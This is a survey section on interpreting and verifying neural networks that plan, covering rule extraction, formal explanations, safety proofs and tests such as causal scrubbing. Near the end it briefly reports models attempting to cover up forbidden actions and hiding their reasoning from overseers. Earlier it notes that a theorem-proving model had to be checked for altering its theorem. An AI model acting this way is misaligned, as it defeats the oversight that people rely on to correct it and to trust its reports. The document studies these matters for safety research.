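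A network needs fewer layers if it writes out its steps. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to write the path from the goal to the root of a tree. It can also learn to write the path from the root to the goal, which it finds in two stages. General graphs are harder because the network must also keep track of the nodes it has visited and return from each dead end to the last node with an unexplored option, a procedure called depth-first search.

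Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* that two layers are enough for depth-first search when the network writes down each node it visits. They measure a layer's size by multiplying its number of attention heads, its width and its numerical precision. A single layer's size must grow with the square of the number of nodes, but with two layers the size needs to grow only slightly faster than the number of nodes. A network with *k* layers, where *k* is at least three, can also look 1 + 2ᵏ⁻³ steps ahead before choosing a branch. That is two steps with three layers and nine with six, so the distance grows exponentially with depth in this construction, as it can in the networks that Saparov and colleagues examined.

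Ma and Sojoudi also proved that training can find the two-layer solution and that the learned solution works on new graphs. Their proof assumes carefully arranged training examples that treat all nodes alike. Saparov and colleagues had less success in practice when they trained three-layer transformers to continue a written depth-first search. The networks learned the task at every size tested but had more difficulty as the graphs grew, and making the networks larger did not help once the researchers counted the extra computation.

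## Turning learned policies into rules, action models and proofs

Reading the weights of trained Sokoban and path-finding networks has only partly explained how they work. Some researchers instead design networks whose rules are easy to extract, or learn readable rules without training a network. Others treat the network as unreadable and prove properties of its choices.

### Extracting action rules from a transformer

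Núñez-Molina, Gómez and Geffner (2025), in *From Next Token Prediction to (STRIPS) World Models*, trained transformers to judge whether each action in a sequence is legal. (STRIPS is the classic way of describing an action by its preconditions and the facts it adds and deletes.) The training sequences were random, and about half of their actions were illegal and labelled as such, so the networks learn what can happen in a domain but not how to reach a goal.

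Their first design, the STRIPS Transformer, has one attention head for each fact. For every action, the head learns three numbers between 0 and 1, which record whether the action needs the fact, changes it and deletes it. Suppose the arm is holding C, and the sequence is the one below. The head for clear(C) should learn these numbers:

| Action | Needs clear(C) | Changes it | Deletes it |
|---|---|---|---|
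| put down C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| pick up B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stack B on C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pick up C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To judge an action *i*, the head gives each earlier action *j* the weight

S(i, j) · ∏ (1 − S(i, k)),

where S(i, j) is 1 if *i* needs the fact and *j* changes it, and the product runs over the actions *k* between them. Only the most recent change gets any weight. For "pick up C", that is "stack B on C", which deleted clear(C), so the action is illegal. For "stack B on C", it is "put down C", which made clear(C) true, so this head has no objection. To extract the rules, the researchers simply treat every learned number above 0.5 as a yes.

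The second design is an ordinary transformer that also uses stick-breaking attention and has no separate signal for position. Its weights don't correspond to particular facts, so the researchers infer the facts from its predictions instead. They add a test action for each fact, which is legal exactly when the fact is true. After each step of a training sequence, they check which test actions the network predicts would be legal, and this gives them the full state. A fact counts as a precondition of an action if it was true at least 95% of the times the action occurred, and the effects are the changes that most often followed. For stacking A on B among eight blocks, this method correctly recovered that the arm must be holding A and B must be clear.

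A standard planner then used the extracted rules to solve new problems. The table shows the percentage it solved in the larger version of each domain, averaged over three training runs.

| Domain | STRIPS Transformer | Stick-breaking transformer | Standard transformer, short sequences | Standard transformer, long sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 8 blocks | 53 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Ferry, 8 cars | 28 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
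| Sliding puzzle, 8 tiles | 63 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Maze, 7×7 | 0 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Logistics, 5 cities | 88 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The additional structure built into the STRIPS Transformer made it easier to interpret but harder to train. It can represent all of these domains exactly, but training often failed to find the right parameter values.

The last two columns come from the same networks and differ only in the length of the sequences used to extract the rules. These networks judged every action correctly in only 24% to 51% of sequences longer than those in training. The rules extracted from short sequences were almost perfect, and so more reliable than the networks themselves. An action's rule depends only on the states just before and after the action, so short sequences are enough to find it, and a planner can then apply it any number of times.

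However, the test actions give the stick-breaking transformer much of the answer, because they specify which facts exist. The STRIPS Transformer has to learn its own set of facts, and the result is harder to read. Its rule for stacking A on B has three preconditions, but the researchers could translate only one, clear(B). Another probably stands for holding(A), since stacking deletes it.

### Learning a policy as rules

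Bonet and Geffner (2025), in *Learning General Policies From Examples*, learn a policy directly as a short list of rules, without a network. To clear a block A in Blocksworld, their method needs two features: whether the arm is holding a block, and the number *n* of blocks above A. The learned policy has two rules and is much the same as the one Ståhlberg and colleagues gave as an example. When the arm is empty, the first rule is to pick up a block so that *n* falls. When the arm is holding a block, the second rule is to put it somewhere that leaves *n* unchanged.

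Suppose C sits on B, B sits on A, and D stands beside them on the table.

| Arm | *n* | Actions the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
| empty | 2 | unstack C from B |
| holding C | 1 | put down C; stack C on D |
| empty | 1 | unstack B from A |
| holding B | 0 | (goal reached) |

Picking up D at the start is legal, but it would not lower *n*. Putting C back on B would raise *n*, so the second rule forbids it.

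This policy can't run forever. An endless run would have to pick up blocks infinitely often, and each pick-up lowers *n*, which starts at a finite number and never rises. If the second rule allowed *n* to change, the arm could lift C and put it back forever. The argument depends only on the form of the rules, so a program can check it without being given a particular problem. To succeed, a policy must not only stop but also avoid dead ends and always have a move available until it reaches the goal.

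To learn such rules, Bonet and Geffner start with plans from a conventional planner and a pool of automatically generated features (13,579 in this case). Their algorithm searches for a simple set of features that distinguishes good moves from bad ones and guarantees that the policy stops. One example plan was enough to learn the rules for clearing a block, and the whole process took ten seconds.

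The method found policies for 20 of 34 domains and timed out on three. In the other eleven, the pool had no feature that changed during some necessary step. Bonet and Geffner attribute this mainly to the same two-variable limit that restricts graph networks.

The successful policies also vary in how readable they are. The policy for full Blocksworld has 24 rules and took more than three hours to learn. It solved all 30 test problems, which had 20 to 45 blocks, but occasionally needed a short search when its rules did not supply a move. For Sokoban with one box on a 7×7 board, the method took nearly eight hours to produce a policy with 50 rules. Bonet and Geffner call that policy highly overfitted to its eight training problems, so it describes those problems more than it describes Sokoban in general.

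### Policies written by language models

Language models can now write such rules. In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (Drexler, Fritzsche and colleagues, October 2026), GPT-6 Astra proposed policies, a second copy of the model looked for problems on which they failed, and a separate program checked that they always stop. The policies solved 1,709 of 1,890 test problems, while Levitron, the best conventional planner tested, solved 1,398. The Blocksworld policy has five rules, took about five minutes to learn and solved all 90 problems in one of the two test sets.

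Some domains are too hard for a policy that never backtracks, so Drexler and colleagues added a *choose rule*, which picks an object and lets the program come back and try another if the first fails. Their policy for Peg Solitaire, in which a peg jumps over a neighbour and removes it, has five rules. Four of them choose a peg, choose where it will land, make the jump and end the move, and the fifth makes the final jump. The policy must stop because every jump removes a peg. The rules are easy to read, but they contain almost no guidance on which jump to make, so the program has to find the right jumps by search each time.

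The search needs little memory, but its running time can grow exponentially with the number of real choices. Twenty choices with two options each give about a million combinations. In the ten domains of one test set where the policies had "choose" rules, they solved 183 of 300 problems, while Levitron solved 237. Most policies without "choose" rules cost between $1 and $2.50 in model fees. The two Sokoban policies cost $48 and $73 and took about ten hours each. The more expensive one has 182 rules and solved 3 of 30 problems.

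The proofs that a policy terminates cover every problem in a domain, but the proofs that it reaches the goal cover only its training problems. Drexler and colleagues also show that when a policy of this kind is guaranteed to terminate, the length of its plans is bounded by a fixed power of the number of objects. Such a policy therefore cannot solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle for every number of disks, because the shortest plan doubles with each extra disk, and it almost certainly cannot solve every Sokoban level.

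In *Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs*, Stein, Jain and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol write a planning program for each domain and then prove that the program solves every valid problem. Both the program and the proof were written in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks proofs. This worked for 12 of 13 domains. In the Spanner domain, for example, the program's strategy is to walk from the shed to the gate, pick up every spanner on the way, and tighten each loose nut with a different spanner.

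A person still has to define what counts as a valid problem. In Spanner, a valid problem has at least as many spanners as nuts and a path that never loops back. The user also supplies facts that stay true throughout a plan, and the strategies started from earlier work. Stein and colleagues had to guard against false proofs too, for instance by checking that the model had not changed the theorem.

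These programs and policies are readable, but they don't show how the language models that wrote them work. GPT-6 Astra might use quite different calculations if it had to choose the next block itself.

### The facts behind a sequence of decisions

Even if the network can't be changed, researchers can ask which facts determine its choices. Selvey, Grastien and Thiébaux (2023), in *Formal Explanations of Neural Network Policies for Planning*, define an explanation as a set of facts about the starting state that guarantees the network will choose the same actions in the same order, whatever the other facts are. They look for a *minimal* explanation, from which no fact can be removed without losing this guarantee. It need not be the smallest possible explanation, because a different set with fewer facts might give the same guarantee.

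In their example, a driver called Yvette needs to use a toll road but has neither cash nor a pass. The policy sends her to a cash machine, then to the toll gate and on to her destination. To explain these decisions, the algorithm starts with every fact about the initial state and tries to drop them one at a time. It can drop the fact that it is Friday, because the policy would make the same decisions on any other day. It can't drop the fact that it is sunny, because in the rain the policy would still send Yvette to the cash machine but then have her buy a pass online. Sunshine therefore stays in the explanation, though a user might reasonably wonder why it matters.

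Given a network's equations and the remaining facts, a constraint solver searches for a state in which the network would choose a different action. Checking a whole sequence at once would require a copy of the network for every step. Selvey and colleagues proved that they can instead carry the known facts forward through each action and check one decision at a time. The number of solver calls is then at most the number of steps times the number of facts, and often lower, because the algorithm can stop following a fact once an action overwrites it.

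They tested this on Action Schema Networks, which have a small module for every action and every fact. The policies solved 71% of 90 Blocksworld problems with up to ten blocks, and the method explained each of those solutions within three hours. In Gripper, where a robot carries balls between two rooms, it explained 93% of the solutions. Most of these explanations contained about a quarter of the input facts, namely the positions of the robot and the balls.

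The method was 5 to 10 times faster than checking whole sequences, but it works only for small networks. The researchers had to use networks with most of their modules removed, and the sliding puzzles had just three tiles. For larger puzzles, they couldn't train networks that were small enough for the solver and good enough to solve them.

An explanation also covers only one run, and the method keeps the goal fixed. The crude policy for three blocks uses five facts and does not depend on the goal. An explanation of its six moves would show how few facts it uses, but not that it would make the same moves for any other goal.

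### Proving that a network avoids failure

Safety verification determines whether a network could ever do something harmful. The simplest version checks single decisions, such as whether a robot could ever move forward with an obstacle directly ahead. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) notes that general tools for verifying networks can do this without a model of the environment. But a decision that looks harmless may lead to a failure several moves later. To rule that out, a verifier has to follow the network's choices through a potentially enormous number of states.

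In *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann (2023) group states to check whether a neural network's policy is safe. Suppose a robot starts on square 1 of a five-square corridor. The goal is square 3, square 5 is a pit, and every move succeeds. The network moves right on squares 1 and 4 and left on squares 2 and 3.

The method starts with two groups, squares 1 to 4 and the pit. A solver finds that the network can move the robot from the first group to the second, because it goes right on square 4. This suggests a path to the pit, but the robot never gets to square 4. The method therefore splits the first group, perhaps into squares 1 and 2 and squares 3 and 4. From squares 1 and 2, the network never moves the robot to another group, so it is safe. In general, the groups allow every path that the network could take and some that it couldn't.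 If no path through the groups leads from the start to a failure, the proof is complete. Otherwise, the method keeps splitting groups until it finds a proof or a real failure.

The network in this example is safe, but the robot never reaches the goal because it moves back and forth between squares 1 and 2. It would also walk straight into the pit from square 4. The proof is still correct because it covers only states that the robot can reach from the allowed starting states.

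Vinzent and colleagues' method was the only one in their experiments that proved any policies safe. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to account for the probabilities of different outcomes.

### Networks made of logical formulas

Much of the difficulty comes from the network's arithmetic. In *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a network that is easier to reason about. Each hidden unit is a logical formula that joins yes-or-no inputs with "and" or with "or". A final layer scores each action by adding up weights for the formulas that are true.

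Formula networks were trained to imitate existing neural policies on 26 problems, including versions of Blocksworld and a problem in which a truck may slip on ice. Some learned to copy the original network's chosen action, and others learned to copy its score for every action.

| | Original networks | Copies of chosen actions | Copies of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | – | at least as often on all 26 problems | at least 50 points less often on 6 problems |
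| Verification finished within 24 hours | 5 of 26 | 12 of 26 | 16 of 26 |

The verifier proved that four of the original networks and four of the networks that copy scores were safe. Most of the formula networks it finished checking were unsafe, especially those that copy chosen actions.

Verification was often at least ten times faster for the formula networks. In two cases where the copy was proved safe, the time fell from 1,523 seconds to 35 and from 22,528 seconds to 43. Part of the gain came from using conditions in the problem's description, such as *y* ≤ 5, as inputs. This made the formulas about five times smaller than using a separate input for every possible value.

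However, the copies that were competitive and the copies that were faster to verify were not always the same networks. For each problem, the researchers trained copies with several settings. To compare performance, they picked the copy that reached the goal most often. To compare verification, they gave priority to copies that were proved safe. Copying scores led to more proofs of safety but sometimes much worse performance.

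Proving that a copy of a network is safe doesn't prove that the original is. On one delivery problem, the copy was safe but the original was not. The verifier ran out of time on 21 of the original networks, and random trials found failures showing that 18 of those were unsafe.

### What the methods make legible

| Method | What a person can read | Guarantee | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Núñez-Molina and colleagues | preconditions and effects | none, but planners succeed with the rules | needs labelled illegal actions |
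| Bonet and Geffner | a whole policy, if it has few rules | the policy always stops | needs suitable features |
| Stein and colleagues | a whole program | solves every valid problem | needs a definition of valid problems |
| Selvey and colleagues | the facts behind one run | same decisions whenever those facts hold | small networks only |
| Vinzent and colleagues | a verdict of safe or unsafe | no failure from the allowed starts | slow for ordinary networks |

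Selvey and colleagues' explanations and the safety proofs depend only on which action a network outputs for each input. If one network selected its moves by estimating distances and another looked up the same moves in a stored table, any explanation or proof that held for one would also hold for the other. These methods therefore cannot show whether a network represents distances, follows a plan or has memorised its answers. The questions put to the stick-breaking transformer have the same limitation, because they reveal its predictions but not how it makes them.

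The readable parts of the STRIPS Transformer and the formula networks are the calculations they perform. But training often failed to find the right rules for the STRIPS Transformer, and a formula network can have as many as 512 formulas in its hidden layer, all contributing to the score of every action. Putrich and colleagues measured how well these networks perform and how quickly a program can verify them, but those measurements don't show whether a person could follow the networks.

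## Testing how much of a network an explanation covers

Even an explanation that a person can follow may be wrong, or may leave out much of what the network does. Three standards matter most:

- *Faithfulness*: the explanation correctly predicts what happens when someone changes the network's activations or weights.
- *Completeness*: the network's performance depends little on anything the explanation leaves out.
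- *Simplicity*: the explanation is much shorter than a list of the network's weights.

An explanation can meet one standard and fail another. Suppose a network estimates how many actions it takes to clear two blocks, *x* and *y*, in separate towers. If the arm starts empty, with *a* blocks above *x* and *b* blocks above *y*, the answer is 2*a* + 2*b* − 1. Component A computes 2*a*, component B computes 2*b*, and a final step adds them and subtracts 1. Both *a* and *b* range from one to five, with every value equally likely.

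| Explanation | Faithful | Complete | Simple |
|---|---|---|---|
| A adds two actions for each block above *x* | yes | no | yes |
| A counts the blocks above *x* and *y*, and B doubles the count | no | yes | yes |
| The full list of weights | yes | yes | no |

The explanation in the top row correctly predicts that editing A to represent one more block above *x* will raise the estimate by 2. But it leaves out B, and replacing B's output with its mean makes the estimate wrong by 2.4 actions on average. The explanation in the middle row produces the right estimate for every state and gives both components a role. But copying A's activations from a state with one more block above *y* would not change the estimate, whereas the explanation implies that the estimate would rise by 2.

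Many findings about planning networks resemble the top row. For example, editing the maze network's cheese channels could redirect the mouse, but other parts of the network also tracked the cheese's location.

### Causal scrubbing

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues turn an explanation into a list of permitted swaps. In their example, a network receives three numbers. According to the explanation, component A checks whether the first number is above 3, B checks whether the second is, D checks whether either condition holds, and C doesn't matter.

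A should compute the same result for the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), since 5 and 8 are both above 3. Researchers can therefore run the network on one input with A's activation from the other. They can take C's activation from any input. In a single run, causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as the explanation allows and measures how much worse the network performs. If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change.

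Causal scrubbing exposes both of the flawed explanations in the Blocksworld example. If only A mattered, B's activation could come from a random state without affecting the estimate, but this substitution leaves the estimate off by 3.2 actions on average. If A counted all the blocks, its activations would be interchangeable between a state with three blocks above *x* and one above *y* and a state with one above *x* and three above *y*, but making that swap in the first state changes the estimate from 7 to 3. An explanation that simply lists all the weights permits no swaps, so it passes automatically. Researchers therefore have to judge simplicity separately.

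Chan and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, and to a two-layer language model's *induction heads*, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. Brinkmann and colleagues later used it on their tree-climbing transformer. Chan and colleagues warn that some wrong explanations will pass, partly because the method tests only which inputs are interchangeable at a given component, not how the component encodes what those inputs have in common.

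It is hard to write an explanation of a larger planner that is specific enough to test. In the Sokoban network, 21 of the 96 channels have no label, so nobody knows which boards should be interchangeable for them. The labelled channels are also a problem, because two squares marked "box right" can have different activations, and small differences determine which of two competing routes the network keeps. Swapping those activations could change the network's move even if both labels were correct.

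### Compact proofs

Causal scrubbing measures performance on a sample of inputs. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead uses explanations to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy over all inputs. Running the network on every input would also prove such a bound, but this soon becomes impossible as inputs get longer. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof.

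Researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks averaged 99.92% accuracy. They work by paying more attention to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Attention rises by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by 1, so 40 gets about twelve times as much attention as 38.

There are almost 17 million possible inputs. The researchers used what they knew about how the network's parts fit together to prove that they needed to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For a list with four different numbers, they check the simpler inputs that use only numbers from that list and have the same largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of those, it must also be right on the full list. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation and replace parts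 of the network with simpler approximations.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Use the whole explanation, with the cheapest approximations | 2 million | 28.3% |

The guarantees get weaker because a proof has to allow for the largest possible error from anything it doesn't account for. In the Blocksworld example, causal scrubbing would give B a random value, which causes an average error of 3.2 actions. A proof that ignored B would have to allow for an error of 8 actions, the difference between having five blocks above *y* and having one.

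Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs partly because a short proof with a strong guarantee requires an accurate, simple explanation. But the guarantee also depends on the mathematician's skill. A better way of bounding the sum of two parts of the network raised the guaranteed accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2% without making the proof noticeably longer. A guarantee may therefore be weak because the proof is poor, even if the explanation is good.

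The main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks is that small errors build up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several matrices separately in a one-layer network, each error was small, but the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless. A DRC network with three layers and three rounds of computation updates its layers nine times before each move, or 270 times in a 30-move solution. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, but these would no longer be proofs.

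### Checking every step of a 2-SAT solver

An explanation can also give the right output through the wrong intermediate steps. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes four axioms that test the steps as well as the output, and applies them to a transformer that decides whether 2-SAT formulas are satisfiable.

A 2-SAT problem asks whether all the conditions in a formula, called clauses, can be true together. Each clause joins two parts with "or", as in "x₀ or x₁" and "x₁ or not x₂". These two clauses are satisfiable together because both are true when x₀ is true and the other variables are false. A network could solve 2-SAT by searching through combinations of true and false, although it isn't a planning problem. The transformer trained on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it classified 99.76% of new ones correctly.

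The researchers found that the network's first layer gathers the two parts of each clause in one place. The second layer then tests whole formulas. Only 34 of its 512 hidden neurons have a noticeable effect on the answer. Each responds mainly to formulas satisfied by certain combinations of values, and strong activation in any one of these neurons is enough to make the network answer "satisfiable". Five variables allow only 32 combinations of values, so the network can in effect try them all. Much faster methods exist for large 2-SAT problems, but the training didn't require one.

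To test this explanation, the researchers needed a way to translate activations into the explanation's terms, such as a list of clauses, and a way to translate them back. The axioms then cover four comparisons:

| | All steps so far | One step alone |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation's intermediate result matches the network's | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 |
| The network's answer stays the same when the explanation supplies that result | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |

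Testing the steps together matters because errors can accumulate. Ten steps that are each wrong for 5% of inputs could together be wrong for 50%.

The account of the first layer identified the right clauses for every test formula, ignoring the order of the two parts. For the 34 neurons, the researchers compared two explanations. One lists the combinations that activate each neuron, and the other uses decision trees, which can also represent combinations that make a neuron less active. The error rates below are upper limits of 95% confidence intervals.

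| Explanation of the neurons | Intermediate result wrong | Network's answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of combinations | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

The simpler explanation was worse at predicting the neurons but better at preserving the answer. An intermediate result counts as wrong if even one of the 34 neurons is wrong. But one active neuron is enough for the answer "satisfiable", so many mistakes about the others don't change the answer. Someone who tested only the answers would have preferred the simpler explanation and missed how often it was wrong about the neurons. Palumbo and colleagues criticise causal scrubbing for comparing outputs without directly checking the intermediate results.

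Their own test has a weakness too. They counted a neuron as active above 0.5 but set active neurons to 2 when they put the explanation's results back into the network. Without this boost, the network's answer changed for 13.5% of formulas with the lists and 24.9% with the decision trees. The strength of the activations evidently affects the network's answer, and neither explanation describes it.

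Whether an explanation passes can depend on the choice of translation. The researchers also tested an existing explanation of a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. The explanation matched perfectly when they treated intermediate results with the same effect on later steps as equal, but it failed on every input when they instead rounded the results of one step to one decimal place.

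### Many explanations for one network

Another problem is that several explanations may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) call an explanation *identifiable* if it is the only one that meets a given standard. They searched for cases where more than one did, using networks small enough to examine exhaustively.

One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. It could also check for "only the first" and "only the second" separately, then see whether either is true. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, and the researchers tried to explain it in two ways:

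- They looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR alone, then for logical operations that matched the neurons in each part. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.
- They started with two algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under swaps similar to those in causal scrubbing. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for both algorithms.

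These totals count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so there are fewer than 45,500 different algorithms. Still, the two algorithms that matched perfectly cannot both be the single correct account of how the network works.

Larger networks made the problem worse. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations of the first kind rose from 38 to 910,000. More than one explanation remained even when the researchers kept only the smallest. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. This fits the results on world models, where success at more goals also left fewer possibilities open.

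XOR may exaggerate the problem, since it has only four possible inputs and a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. There are far more possible Sokoban levels, so a wrong explanation has more chances to fail there. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks needs to show why. They also trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts of its last few layers that worked equally well.

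When two explanations of a network are equally successful but disagree, whether the disagreement matters depends on what the explanation is for. Someone who wants to redirect a maze solver can use any explanation that predicts the effect of editing the network. But if they want to know whether the network compares plans before choosing one, they can't tell from two equally successful explanations that disagree on this point. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter tests, including a requirement to justify everything that an explanation leaves out.

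In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work in the same way without choosing an explanation of how either works. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then compare the activations. If a network's activations are no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, the two networks probably share an algorithm. The score is 1 when the comparison can't tell the networks apart and 0 when it always can.

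They tested this on 600 transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The researchers had designed the algorithms, so they knew the right answers. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs that sorted the list in different ways averaged 0.43, while pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01.

They also tried it on language models completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two model families but 0.13 between them, which agrees with earlier studies of how these models do the task. A Pythia model with 160 million parameters matched one with 2.8 billion, so an explanation of the small model might also cover the large one.

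A similar comparison could show whether DRC networks trained from different random weights share one planning method. However, Sun and Toneva relied on earlier research to identify which components of the language models they could safely alter. Researchers would have to identify the equivalent components of a Sokoban network, which is much of the work of explaining one.

### Whether to aim for a full explanation

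Some of the largest interpretability teams have stopped making full explanation their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on AI safety. Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026). Anthropic's team had long aimed to break networks into understandable components and describe how those components interact, but it now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

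Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency. Anthropic needs to investigate misbehaviour by its models now, including attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Reading a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable for catching such behaviour, because newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. A tool that detects one kind of hidden reasoning could be useful long before anyone can explain the whole model.

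Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about large networks, and argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, partly because of a famous neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes much of this apparent mixing to weak tools and to design flaws in one early image network. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but in networks with ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% were.

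Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if it is right, understanding the neurons would not be enough to explain a planner. Researchers have labelled most of the Sokoban network's channels and still can't say how it decides when to leave one box and move another.

Palumbo and colleagues concede that small networks may have no practical use, but say that analysing them has helped researchers develop their methods. Researchers can also use small networks to test whether those methods work. Méloux and colleagues could count the competing explanations only because their networks were tiny, and Sun and Toneva could check their scores because they had designed the algorithms themselves.

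Completeness also matters more when researchers conclude that a network doesn't do something. They can show that a network represents a route by finding its representation of the route and changing it, but to show that it never compares routes, they have to rule out a comparison anywhere in the network. Taufeeque and colleagues found no competing plans when they probed their Sokoban network, but found some when they later examined its channels and weights.
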